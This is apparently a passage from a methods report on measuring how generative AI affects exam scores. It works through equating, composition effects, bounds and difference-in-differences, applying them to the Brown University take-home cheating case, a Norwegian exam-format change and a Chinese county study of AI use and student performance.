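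Suresh and Rawat argue that such adjustments can fail when an exam and its takers change, as happened with the SAT's redesign in 2016 and the spread of test-optional admissions. Testing organisations can check for such failures by giving old exams to new students. *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2012) used this method with exams from 2005 and 2010 and reports at most a moderate upward drift in the mathematics scale. *A Scale Drift Study* (Liu, Curley and Low, 2009) reports a downward drift between 1994 and 2001. The adjustment is therefore imperfect, but neither check covers the years after 2012.

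The method also assumes that GPT-4 had not seen the questions. To test this, Suresh and Rawat reworded 203 questions from four years. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 60.1%, and the differences between years stayed almost the same. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain the trend. But rewording leaves the mathematics unchanged, so GPT-4 could still have done better on recent exams because its training data included more worked solutions to similar problems.

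The assumption that the same questions are hard for a model and for people is weaker. GPT-4 did worse on questions that the College Board had rated hard, but those ratings stopped in 2014, so Suresh and Rawat trained a classifier to predict them for later exams. The share of questions it predicted to be hard rose slightly over the years, and GPT-4 improved most on those questions. If the predictions are right, the exam became easier for GPT-4 but not for people. However, the classifier was right only 79% of the time on older questions, so it could have missed a real change in difficulty for people.

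Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested whether questions that are hard for students are also hard for AI. They estimated each question's difficulty for AI by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models. On SAT mathematics, these estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with difficulty for students, and nearly a third of the questions that students found hardest were solved by more than 90% of the models. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the correlation was 0.13.

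Many exam questions have DIF between models and people, so a change in the mix of questions can raise a model's score without making the exam easier for students. The 2016 redesign brought more word problems and less geometry. Suresh and Rawat also had to leave out the questions with figures, a third of the total, because a text-only model could not read them. The preprint reports similar trends with a later version of GPT-4 and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this is little reassurance, because Li and colleagues found that models' judgements of difficulty agree more with each other than with students' results.

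### What a school would need to record

All of these methods need more than total scores. In spring 2026, students in an economics course at Brown University averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm. On the supervised final, the 59 who completed the course averaged 48.8. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, found a correlation of only 0.06 between students' two scores, whereas exams that measured the same knowledge should have given 0.4 to 0.7. Copied midterm answers could explain this, but so could a final on largely different material, and the published totals are not enough to tell which. The answers to individual questions were more informative. Many students proved one result with the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when the professor, Roberto Serrano, gave it the questions.

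A school that wanted to test for uneven shifts would need:

- each student's answer to each question, including which wrong option the student chose
- some questions that it repeated word for word, either before and after chatbots arrived or in supervised and unsupervised sittings, with a record of the conditions
- several sets of answers to the same questions from the chatbots that students could use at the time
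- several hundred students in each group.

With 100 students in each group and a success rate near 50%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 7 points, so even the largest shifts in the chemistry example could be due to chance. With 400 in each group, the standard error is 3.5 points. Testing 22 questions at the 5% level would also flag about one even if nothing had changed.

It is worth recording which wrong options students pick, because a well-prepared student and a good chatbot give the same right answers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) proposes that teachers choose one wrong option at random for each multiple-choice question and subtly alter the question's image so that an AI assistant tends to pick that option. If there are four options and the alteration doesn't influence people, a student working alone will pick the teacher's option in about a third of their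 mistakes. If that student makes ten mistakes, the chance that eight or more match the teacher's options is only 0.3%. The method is not designed to catch students who use AI for only a few questions or who check its answers.

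## When the people being measured change

An exam's average score can change because different people took it, even if the questions are identical and no one used a chatbot during the exam. An analyst who knows which groups the students belong to can measure this composition effect with arithmetic alone.

### Splitting a change in an average

The American sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955. A class average is the sum, over all groups of students, of each group's share of the class (*s*) multiplied by that group's own average (*m*). Between year 1 and year 2 it therefore changes by

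Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2 + Σ (m₂ − m₁) × (s₁ + s₂)/2

The whole change equals the sum on the left, which comes from changed group shares, plus the sum on the right, which comes from changed results within groups.

In this invented example, a course has students who major in the subject and students who don't.

| | Share in year 1 | Average in year 1 | Share in year 2 | Average in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
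| Majors | 80% | 80 | 40% | 82 |
| Non-majors | 20% | 50 | 60% | 54 |
| Whole class | 100% | 74 | 100% | 65.2 |

Both groups improved, yet the class average fell by 8.8 points. The change in the groups' shares of the class lowered the average by 11.6 points (−0.4 × 81 + 0.4 × 52), while the better results within groups raised it by 2.8 (2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4). Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Someone who saw only the class averages could conclude that students were learning less.

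Reweighting gives the average the class would have had if the mix of students had stayed the same. Majors are 40% of the class in year 2 instead of 80%, so the analyst gives each major a weight of 2 and each non-major a weight of 1/3. The year 2 average becomes 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 54 = 76.4, a gain of 2.4 points. Applying the year 2 mix to both years gives a gain of 3.2 points, because non-majors improved more than majors and make up more of the year 2 class. Kitagawa's 2.8 is halfway between the two.

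Both methods correct only for recorded differences. Suppose non-majors who had programmed at school average 60 in both years, and those who hadn't average 40. If the share with experience rises from 50% to 70%, the non-majors' average rises from 50 to 54. This accounts for their entire improvement in the table, although students with the same background did no better than before. An analyst who didn't know about the school programming would mistake those 4 points for better performance by similar students. Reweighting also fails if a group is missing altogether, because there is nobody in it to give more weight to.

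### When AI changes who is measured

Kitagawa's formula gives the size of a composition effect but not its cause. In the example, if the university cut admissions to the major for reasons unrelated to AI, as Berkeley did, the loss of 11.6 points comes from a confounder. If non-majors joined because a chatbot made the homework manageable, the change in the mix is a mediator, and the loss is part of AI's effect on the class average. Reweighting to the year 1 mix would then remove part of the effect, and the analyst would report that AI came with a gain of 2.4 points.

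Someone deciding whether majors should use chatbots needs the change among majors. Someone asking why the course average fell needs the composition effect too, along with the reason for it. (Payroll data raise a similar problem when the firms in the sample change.)

### The numbers from Brown

Enrolment and attendance both changed in ECON 1170, the Brown University economics course whose midterm and final scores barely correlated. Roberto Serrano had taught the course for nearly two decades with in-person exams. After a gunman killed two students at Brown in December 2025, he promised take-home exams for the spring so that anxious students could avoid the classroom. That spring, 86 students enrolled. The course had never had more than 30 before, and sometimes had only eight, according to Pascual (2026), in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*.

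Students took the closed-book midterm on March 5, with practically unlimited time. *Humanity has chosen to become idiots* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the average was 96 and 40 students scored 100. The usual range of averages is less certain. Gioino gives 65 to 80, while *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026) quotes Serrano as saying 65 to 85.

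Serrano then announced an in-person final and told the class that the midterm would count only if the two sets of marks had roughly similar distributions. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine stayed enrolled but did not take the final, according to an Inside Higher Ed article excerpted in beSpacific's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI to Cheat*. The other 59 of the 86 took it. Pascual writes that 89 students took the midterm, but also that 59 took the final and 27 did not, which adds up to 86. Of the 27, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. The average on the final was 48.6 in most detailed accounts, 48 in others and 48.8 in Topaz and Bahl's analysis.

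### Bounding the effect of the missing students

The 27 absences explain almost none of the fall in the average from 96 to 48.6. Even if all 27 had scored 100 on the midterm, the 59 who stayed would have averaged (86 × 96 − 27 × 100) / 59 = 94.2 on it. Their average therefore fell by at least about 45 points between the two exams, and the absences account for at most about 2 points of the overall fall.

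A harder problem is what the whole class would have averaged on the final. Nobody knows how the missing students would have done, but their marks had to lie between 0 and 100. Worst-case bounds come from filling in those two extremes:

lowest possible average = (59 × 48.6 + 27 × 0) / 86 = 33.3

highest possible average = (59 × 48.6 + 27 × 100) / 86 = 64.7

| Assumed average of the 27 missing students | Average of all 86 |
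|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 |
| 48.6, the same as those who took the final | 48.6 |
| 65, the lowest average on any earlier final | 53.7 |
| 95, the best mark on this final | 63.2 |
| 100 | 64.7 |

According to beSpacific's excerpt, no earlier final had averaged below 65. So the class would have set a record low even if every missing student had taken the exam and scored perfectly, though only by 0.3 points. The margin is much wider under more plausible assumptions. If the missing students stayed away because they expected to do badly, the average for all 86 would have been below 48.6.

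These bounds hold whatever the reason for the absences, but they are often wide. Here the gap between them is 31 points, because 31% of the class is missing and marks can range over 100 points. The failure rate is just as uncertain. Gioino reports that 19 of the 59 failed (32%), but the rate among all 86 could have been anywhere from 22% to 53%.

### What the final was measuring

The bounds account for the missing marks but not for the difficulty of the final, which had no anchor items linking it to the midterm or to earlier finals. The final was also a three-hour exam in a classroom, where the students who had most wanted to avoid classrooms may have done worse than they would have at home with the same knowledge. A large fall was likely anyway, because a return to the averages of Serrano's earlier in-person midterms would have meant a drop of 16 to 31 points from 96.

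The bounds also assume a fixed group of 86 enrolled students, although most of them might not have enrolled in another year. Pascual describes the usual students as few but very good. If 30 of the 59 students who took the final were of that kind and averaged 65, no worse than the weakest earlier class, an average of 32 among the other 29 would bring the class average down to 48.6. The newcomers would then account for the entire record low.

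The arrival of newcomers cannot explain the midterm scores in the same way. The class scored at least 11 points higher than usual, but a bigger and less selective class should have scored lower.

AI may also have increased enrolment in the course. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that the syllabus had promised a take-home midterm and final, and Serrano thinks this is why enrolment tripled. Take-home exams are more attractive when a chatbot can write the answers. If that is why weaker students enrolled, their weak preparation is a mediator. But take-home exams also suit students who work slowly or are afraid of classrooms, and the enrolment figure doesn't show how many students enrolled for each reason.

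Brown could reweight the 2026 class to match earlier ones using students' previous marks in mathematics and economics. That would show whether the newcomers were less prepared, but it would not correct for their reasons for enrolling, which transcripts don't record.

### Is mass cheating the only explanation?

Serrano told Svrluga that it was "basically impossible" to explain the data without massive cheating. The argument has four premises: the midterm marks were too high for a harder exam, many answers resembled ChatGPT's, the students who left when the final moved to a classroom mostly had perfect marks, and those who stayed did far worse.

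Serrano judged the midterm to be harder than earlier ones. This is reasonable, because the questions changed the assumptions of models taught in class and asked students to work out which statements were still true. But Serrano made it harder because students had unlimited time, which makes any exam easier, and the course had no earlier take-home exam to compare it with. Students could also have broken the closed-book rule by opening their notes, without using AI. Extra time and notes could plausibly have raised the average above its usual range, but they less convincingly explain why nearly half the class got everything right.

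The resemblance to ChatGPT is better evidence of AI use, because it depends much less on how hard the exam was or who enrolled. The answers shared a convoluted argument, a proof by contradiction where a direct proof would have been simpler. It would help to know how often students chose such proofs before chatbots existed, which old exam papers might show. The Brown Daily Herald also reports that students who often studied together handed in "absolutely identical" exams, with points lost on the same questions. If they copied from each other, which is still cheating, one ChatGPT answer could have ended up in several exams, and the number of matching answers would overstate how many students consulted a chatbot. Pascual reports that at least 50 students cheated, without explaining how Serrano arrived at the figure.

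Of the 40 students with perfect midterms, 22 left (55%), compared with 5 of the other 46 (11%). If the 27 who left had been a random selection from the class, about 13 would have had perfect marks, and the chance of 22 or more would be below 1 in 10,000. Some of the gap has an innocent explanation, since students with perfect marks had the most to lose if Serrano voided the midterm. He eventually did so and raised the weight of the final from 50% to 80%, according to Pascual and The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. But a student who had honestly earned 100 on a hard exam had good reason to expect a decent mark on the final. The departures suggest that many of these students doubted they could repeat their result under supervision, though they don't show whether the students had used AI, notes or help from a friend.

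Of the 59 who stayed, only two scored within 10% of their midterm mark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*. The Decoder describes three who went from 100 to zero. Serrano had announced the comparison in advance, which is better than finding a pattern afterwards. But the midterm would probably have failed this test even without cheating, because its average of 96 was well above the normal in-person average of 65 to 80. The size of the fall is more informative than the fact that marks fell, but newcomers and a hard final could have inflated it.

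Together, the premises make widespread cheating on the midterm by far the most likely explanation. Extra time and a different intake would not lead dozens of students to the same odd proof, or drive away mainly those with perfect marks. The evidence is weaker on how many students used AI, and it does not show that AI caused the record low on the final. Scores may have fallen because students who copied their midterm answers had learned less, or because the newcomers knew less to begin with. No formal finding has settled the matter. Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026) quotes a statement in which the university said that Serrano had not supplied the details it needed to pursue the allegations.

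### A compulsory course that changed its exam

Students in a compulsory course cannot have chosen it for its exam format, so one of the main problems at Brown does not arise. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) examines such a course, Organizational Theory and Leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any resources, including AI once it was available. In 2025 the university responded to AI by moving the exam to a supervised room and banning all aids. The syllabus, grading criteria and main examiner stayed the same. The questions changed each year but kept the same structure, and the examiners discussed the risk of marking the 2025 answers down for less polished prose.

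The study covers 1,066 grades, from cohorts of 179 to 263 students. The failure rate was between about 3% and 6% in each of the take-home years and 18.4% in 2025. Bs and Cs became less common, while the share of As hardly changed. A chi-square test compared the observed grades with those expected if 2025 had followed the earlier pattern. The difference was far too large to be chance (χ² = 60.62, p < 0.001), and failing grades accounted for about 81% of the test statistic.

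The paper suggests that AI had been carrying weaker students over the pass mark and that some had come to depend on it. One difficulty is that failures were already rare before ChatGPT existed:

| Exam format | 2021–22, before ChatGPT | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home, all resources allowed | about 3–6% failed | about 3–6% failed (2023 and 2024) |
| Supervised, no aids | no such exam | 18.4% failed (2025) |

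If AI had saved many students from failing, the take-home failure rate should have dropped as chatbots spread. It rose modestly until 2023, then fell in 2024, when AI use was widespread. The paper interprets that fall as a sign that AI was suppressing failures. But the fall was at most about 3 points, and with roughly 213 students a year, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 2 points.

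Perhaps 18% of students would also have failed a supervised exam in 2021. They would have had no notes, less time and more anxiety, which matter most to students near the pass mark, whether or not chatbots exist. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the loss of AI from these other changes. Alternatively, only 5% might have failed in 2021, which would mean that students had since become less able to work unaided. AI could also have kept the take-home failure rate steady while students' knowledge declined. The grades fit all of these explanations, because nobody took the supervised exam before chatbots arrived.

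Cohorts can differ even when the course is compulsory, because admissions and earlier schooling can change. The 2025 students had also spent more of their education with chatbots available. The dataset contains only final grades, so researchers cannot use it to reweight the 2025 cohort to match the earlier ones.

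## Difference-in-differences and the assumption of parallel trends

The Norwegian study could compare its 2025 students only with earlier cohorts. Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that went through the same period without the change in AI use. The estimate is the change in the affected group minus the change in the comparison group.

### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, some students at a school start using chatbots between the autumn and spring exams, and the rest never do. The spring exam is harder, which lowers everyone's score by 6 points, and using chatbots lowers the users' scores by another 5 points.

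| | Autumn | Spring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start using AI | 70 | 59 | −11 |
| Never use AI | 66 | 60 | −6 |
| Difference | 4 | −1 | −5 |

Comparing the users with their own earlier scores gives a fall of 11 points, which includes the harder exam. Comparing the two groups in spring gives a gap of only 1 point, because the users started out ahead. Difference-in-differences avoids both errors:

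(59 − 70) − (60 − 66) = −5

This works for any numbers. If the users start at *u* and the non-users at *n*, the exam changes everyone's score by *d*, and AI changes the users' scores by *e*, then

[(u + d + e) − u] − [(n + d) − n] = e

The starting levels and the common change cancel, so the analyst doesn't need anchor items to measure how much harder the exam was. The non-users' change provides the counterfactual, which is that without AI the users would also have dropped by 6 points, from 70 to 64. They scored 59, so the estimated effect of AI is 59 − 64 = −5 points.

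Suppose the two groups attend different schools and only the users' exam gets harder. The users still fall from 70 to 59, but the non-users stay at 66. The estimate is −11, more than twice the true effect. If only the non-users' exam gets harder, the users fall to 65 and the non-users to 60, and the estimate is −5 − (−6) = +1, which makes AI seem to help.

Even when both groups take the same exam, comparing their changes in scores may not completely cancel the effect of a change in the exam's difficulty. In the Rasch model, making a question one unit harder lowers a student's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 27%, but a stronger student's from 88% to 73%. Difference-in-differences is therefore safer when the two groups start at similar levels.

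The same calculation can take the form of a regression:

score = constant + group effect × (AI user) + period effect × (spring) + β × (AI user in spring) + error

In the first example, the constant is 66, the group effect 4, the period effect −6 and β −5. With repeated scores for the same students, analysts usually give each student a separate effect:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is student i's usual level, φₜ is whatever shifts everyone's score in period t, and Dᵢₜ is 1 once the student starts using AI and 0 before. With two periods, β equals the estimate from the table, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a review of the method. The regression also gives a standard error. Either way, the result is the average effect on the students who started using AI, and the effect on the others might have been different.

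### The assumptions, and how AI breaks them

Parallel trends is the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without AI. The groups may differ in level, as they do in the example, but whatever makes them differ must have the same effect before and after one group starts using AI. This assumption tends to fail for AI because students may start using a chatbot just when they stop following lessons, in which case their marks would have fallen without it.

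The no-anticipation assumption is that AI has no effect before its recorded start. It fails if a student uses a friend's account for months before registering, or if a school changes its exams because it expects chatbots. The "before" score then already contains part of the effect, and subtracting it removes that part from the estimate. As one remedy, *{did2s}* (2021), a guide to a software package, suggests moving the start date a few periods earlier.

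Difference-in-differences also requires that AI use in one group does not affect the other (no spillover). This is hard to guarantee in a classroom, where a student without a chatbot can copy from a classmate who has one. If the non-users in the example lost 2 points this way, they would score 58 and the estimate would shrink to −11 − (−8) = −3.

Finally, group membership must be stable. Students can leave, as they did at Brown, and non-users can become users during the study. Search engines and phones now have AI built in, so people can become users without deciding to, and the remaining non-users become a smaller and more unusual group.

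### Event studies and pre-trends

With data for many months, analysts usually draw an event-study plot. The horizontal axis shows months since each person started using AI, with negative numbers for the months before. The vertical axis shows how far the gap between the groups has moved from its value in the month before the start. If the points for the earlier months stay near zero, the groups were moving together, but if they slope, the gap was already changing before AI use began, which is called a pre-trend.

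A flat pre-trend is encouraging because it shows that the groups changed equally before AI could have made them differ. But parallel trends is an assumption about what would have happened afterwards without AI, which nobody observes. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that the assumption is untestable if all treated groups start treatment at the same time, and at best partly testable if they start at different times.

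Roth and colleagues add that tests for pre-trends often have low power. Suppose the gap between the two groups widens by half a point a month for reasons unrelated to AI. Over the three months before adoption it widens by 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant if the standard error is 1 point. Ten months after adoption, the same drift has added 5 points, which look like an effect of AI on the plot. Proceeding only when the test finds no significant pre-trend can increase the bias, because it favours samples in which chance hid the drift.

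The way analysts date adoption can also create a false effect. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues dated researchers' adoption of AI to the first month in which a detector flagged at least one of their abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that the more papers a researcher posts in a month, the more chances the detector has to flag one. If it flags each abstract with a probability of 20%, the chance of at least one flag is 20% with one paper and 49% with three. Months without a flag therefore tend to have few papers, and output seems to rise after "adoption" even if AI has no effect. In the simplest version of their model, a 20% flag rate produces a false rise of 25%. They also simulated 100,000 researchers on whom AI had no effect. A standard test found a positive effect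 in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when they drew the adoption dates at random.

### How large a violation would overturn the result

In 2023, the econometricians Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a way to measure how much a result depends on parallel trends. The analyst finds the largest period-to-period change in the gap between the groups before adoption. The method then allows unexplained changes of up to M times that size in each period after adoption, and widens the confidence interval to match. M = 0 means exact parallel trends, as *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) notes. M = 1 allows unexplained changes as large as the largest one before adoption. The breakdown value is the largest M at which the interval still excludes zero.

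In the exam example, suppose the standard error is 1 point and the largest earlier shift was 2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to −3, so an unexplained shift of 3 points would be enough for it to reach zero. Dividing 3 by the largest earlier shift gives a breakdown value of roughly 1.5.

Published results can be much more fragile. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) estimates how AI search affected the discussion site Reddit, and reports breakdown values of 0.30 for daily comments and 0.50 for the daily number of commenters. A departure from parallel trends less than a third as large as the largest earlier one would be enough to make the effect on comments statistically insignificant.

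If the groups were already drifting apart steadily, a second version of the method suits the data better. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes this version, which extends the pre-trend in a straight line and allows limited departures from it. Both versions use the past to judge what could go wrong later, so they offer little protection against a new kind of disturbance that begins at adoption.

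### When people start at different times

Because students start using AI in different months, the regression with student and month effects partly compares new users with students who already use AI, which Roth and colleagues call a "forbidden" comparison. Suppose AI lowers a student's score by 5 points in the first month of use and by a total of 12 points by the second. One group starts in February and another in March. Between February and March, the new users lose 5 points while the earlier users lose another 7. With the earlier users as the comparison group, the estimate is −5 − (−7) = +2, so AI seems to raise scores even though it lowered every student's score.

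The regression averages such comparisons with sound ones. If the effect grows over time, the estimate can be too small or have the wrong sign. According to *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022), an event-study plot from the same kind of regression can also show a pre-trend where none exists.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method, published in 2021, avoids the forbidden comparisons. For students who start in month *g*, the effect in a later month *t* is

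effect(g, t) = average change from month g − 1 to month t among students who started in month g − average change over the same months among students who never started

Students who have not started by month *t* can also serve as the comparison group. The analyst repeats the comparison for every starting month and every later month, then averages the effects by length of use, for example all the effects after six months. Each effect is calculated from a two-by-two table like the one in the first example, so the method still depends on parallel trends.

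### The study of 26,811 Chinese students

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used this method in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* to study 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of scores from monthly closed-book exams, along with homework scores and the times when students opened and submitted assignments online. In a June 2025 survey, students reported when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had started by then, and the other 20% served as the comparison group.

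Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen by about 19 minutes, from 64. But their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. (All percentages are relative to the average score of students not using AI.) The drop in exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off.

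The fall of 20% equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 8th percentile. For comparison, Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, cites a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI-based tutoring in Nigeria. But the 1.4 figure depends heavily on which scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. Averaging seven to nine subjects evens out students' strong and weak subjects, which makes the standard deviation small. In mathematics alone, a fall of 22% is only 0.84 standard deviations. The scores used also include some from after AI had spread students further apart, which makes the standard deviation larger. Measured against the spread in September 2022, which is available for grades 9 and 12, the 20% fall would be nearly 2 standard deviations.

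Before adoption, the two groups' scores moved together, and future users were only about 0.2% ahead. The groups were also similar in family income, sex and earlier scores. The paper doesn't report a Rambachan–Roth test. As a rough calculation, if the gap before adoption never shifted by more than 0.2 points a month, M = 1 would allow a drift of 2 points over ten months. M would need to be about 10 to explain a fall of 20 points.

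The choice of estimator makes only a modest difference. Over all months after adoption, the simple regression gives an average fall of 10.4%, and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gives 13.5%. This gap is in the expected direction, because the simple regression tends to underestimate an effect that grows over time. For months six to ten, both methods give a fall of 20%.

### Recalled dates and the students who never started

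Some students had to remember when they had started using AI more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in their AI apps, but the researchers could not see whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had reported dates that were too late, scores would have begun to fall before the reported start, but they did not. Dates that were too early would make the effect seem to build more slowly without changing its final size.

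The first reply is persuasive. If a tenth of users had reported a start date three months too late, their scores would have fallen by perhaps 10 points before that date, lowering the average for all users by about 1 point. That is several times the gap in the data. But the reply does not cover students who worked out their start date from when their marks began to fall. Their marks would drop at the reported date whatever the cause. Registration records from the app companies would settle the question.

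Some students may also have hidden their AI use because teachers sent out the survey. If many had, homework times in the comparison group should have fallen, but they stayed at about 64 minutes.

Students who resisted AI until 2025 may also be unusual in ways that family income and earlier marks don't reveal. Students who started later would make a good alternative comparison group, and the paper reports nearly the same results with them included. But the estimates and standard errors for exam scores, homework scores and homework time all match to the second decimal place, which is unlikely when the comparison groups contain different students. The alternative analysis may not have run as intended, so it adds little support for the main results.

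The sample also leaves out anyone who had left school before the survey, and it has past scores only from each student's current school. Only students in grades 9 and 12 have three years of data, and most of the evidence on long-term use comes from them.

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, notes that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers write the monthly exams, so AI users could have faced harder ones, as in the second version of the invented example. Exams that were identical across the county are a good check on this, and the fall on those exams was 23%.

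Strömberg and colleagues also looked for spillovers by testing whether non-users did worse in classes with more AI users. They estimated that non-users' scores fell by 1.1 points when a class went from having no users to being almost entirely users, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 1.1. Spillovers of that size could not explain the main result.

### Were the students already disengaging?

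Demombynes asks whether some students turned to AI because a parent had migrated for work. Such a child might stop studying and start having a chatbot do the homework in the same month. The data would then show no pre-trend, so the Rambachan–Roth method would not reveal the problem.

Strömberg and colleagues answer that scores almost never fall this far without AI. They found only five non-users whose scores dropped by more than 20% of the average over six months. The evidence from 2022 and 2023 is the most useful because few students used AI then, so most of those who lost interest in school would appear among the non-users. Demombynes accepts that such shocks cannot explain the whole drop, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than estimated because of them.

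Another reason to doubt that disengagement explains the result is that so many students used chatbots. Most of the county's students would have had to lose interest in school around the time they first tried one, while classmates with almost the same earlier marks did not.

The non-users' scores are surprisingly stable. According to a note in the paper's appendix, even a fall of 12 points occurred in only 4 of 212,370 monthly observations. Illness, family trouble and changes in the exams would normally cause more falls of that size. The researchers' reply relies on this stability, so it would be useful to know why scores in this county varied so little.

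Students who used AI for at least five hours a week lost 30%, compared with 5% for those who used it for up to an hour. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but disengaged students might also use it more. A randomised trial in Turkey, cited in the paper, is better evidence because students did not choose whether to have access. Those who could get direct answers from an AI tool scored 17% lower on a closed-book mathematics exam in the same session.

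About a fifth of established AI users still spent at least 50 minutes on each assignment, and their exam scores were similar to those of non-users who spent as long. The essay *the 50 percent problem* quotes the Google researcher Blake Richards, who concluded that AI users do as well as non-users or better once one controls for study time. But homework time is a mediator, meaning that AI use affects scores partly by changing it, so controlling for it removes part of the effect of AI use.

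### The entrance exams

The falls of 18% on the college entrance exam and 24% on the senior high school entrance exam come from a weaker design. Students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers used the monthly exam before AI adoption as the baseline. They could not check for pre-trends because the data include nobody who started using AI after the June 2025 exams. In a placebo test, future users and non-users had almost the same scores on the 2022 high school entrance exam.

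Both figures apply only to students who had used AI for at least two years, and few students in the county had started that early. Across all users, the average fall was 7% on each exam. Strömberg and colleagues argue that the fall was smaller for recent users because entrance exams cover several years of material, much of which these students had learned before they started using AI. This is plausible, but the earliest users may also have differed from later ones. They tended to have higher marks, and the study finds larger losses among students with higher marks.

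### What the estimate implies for the whole county

If 80% of students eventually lose 20%, the county's average should fall by 16%. Many students had started using AI only recently, so Strömberg and colleagues calculate smaller falls of 3.4% by June 2024 and 9.9% by June 2025. *The 50 percent problem* reports much larger falls in "overall student performance", of 24% and 18%, but these are the entrance-exam figures for students with at least two years of AI use.

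The published data do not show whether the county's results actually fell by 9.9%. Across all 30 months, the average monthly exam score was 95.5, on a scale where students not using AI average 100. AI users supplied a third of the observations, so an average effect of −13.5% on their scores implies an overall average of 100 − 0.33 × 13.5 = 95.5. The two figures match almost automatically, because the non-users define the 100. Testing whether results fell would require the county's average for each month on exams of known difficulty, or a comparison with counties where fewer students used AI, and the paper has neither.

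Strömberg and colleagues suggest that teachers may not have noticed the fall because each usually sees only one subject, and in a single subject about 4% of monthly observations for non-users show a fall as large as the estimated effect. But that figure is for individual students. The average of a class of 50 or 60 varies much less, so a fall of 10% should have been noticeable unless the exams had become easier.

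The 2025 PISA results allow a loose outside check on the Chinese study's estimate. On the mathematics part of the Chinese entrance exams, the average across all students was about 5%, or 0.18 standard deviations, below the non-users' level. Mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, or about 0.09 standard deviations on PISA's scale. If AI had harmed students in OECD countries as much as the Chinese study estimates, it would have lowered their scores by about twice that much.

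## Third comparisons and placebo tests in studies of grades and study time

Checking earlier months cannot prove that the AI users and non-users in the Chinese study would have kept following the same trend without AI. Researchers can look for further evidence by adding a third comparison, or by repeating the analysis somewhere AI should have made no difference and seeing whether an "effect" still appears.

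### The triple difference

A triple difference is one difference-in-differences minus another. The economist Jonathan Gruber introduced it in 1994 to study American laws that made health insurance cover childbirth. Comparing changes in states with and without such a law would have mixed the law's effect with anything else that changed in those states. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Caron, 2025) explains that Gruber therefore also compared workers likely to use the coverage with workers unlikely to use it, such as single men.

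The same idea works for grades. Some courses set a lot of writing, which chatbots can do, and others set little. In both kinds, some instructors grade mostly homework and others mostly supervised exams. These invented figures show how many percentage points the share of A grades rose after ChatGPT's release:

| | Mostly homework | Mostly exams |
|---|---|---|
| Writing courses | +12 | +4 |
| Other courses | +3 | +1 |
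| Difference | 9 | 3 |

triple difference = (12 − 3) − (4 − 1) = 6

In these figures, all instructors became more generous by 1 point, those who teach writing by another 3, and those who grade homework by another 2. AI added 6 points where students write at home. A difference-in-differences among the homework courses gives 9 points, because it includes the writing instructors' extra 3 points of generosity in the effect of AI. Writing instructors in the exam courses became more generous by the same extra 3 points, but AI did not affect grades there. Subtracting those 3 points from 9 gives the correct effect of 6.

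The triple difference needs what Liu (2026), in *Matched Triple-Differences*, calls parallel gaps, which means that without AI, the gap between writing courses and other courses would have changed equally in both columns. It does not need parallel trends in either column. Parallel gaps allows for causes that parallel trends rules out, but Liu points out that neither assumption implies the other, so adding a comparison can make a good estimate worse. Suppose the writing instructors had not become more generous, but those who set exams had made them harder, which cut their share of As by 2 points. The homework courses alone would give the correct 6 points, but the triple difference would give 6 − (−2) = 8.

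The extra comparison also adds noise. If all four changes are equally uncertain, the standard error is about 1.4 times that of an ordinary difference-in-differences.

### Placebo tests and negative controls

A placebo test of AI's effect on grades might repeat the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in 2019, or apply it to marks that no chatbot could have influenced. An outcome or group that AI should not affect is called a negative control. If the analysis also finds an effect on grades in AI-exposed courses at the false 2019 release date, something else changed those grades, and it may have distorted the real estimate too.

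Researchers need not abandon a study that fails a placebo test. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) recommends that the main estimate account for the bias found in the placebo group. A simple way to do this is a triple difference, which subtracts any apparent effect in the group that AI should not have affected.

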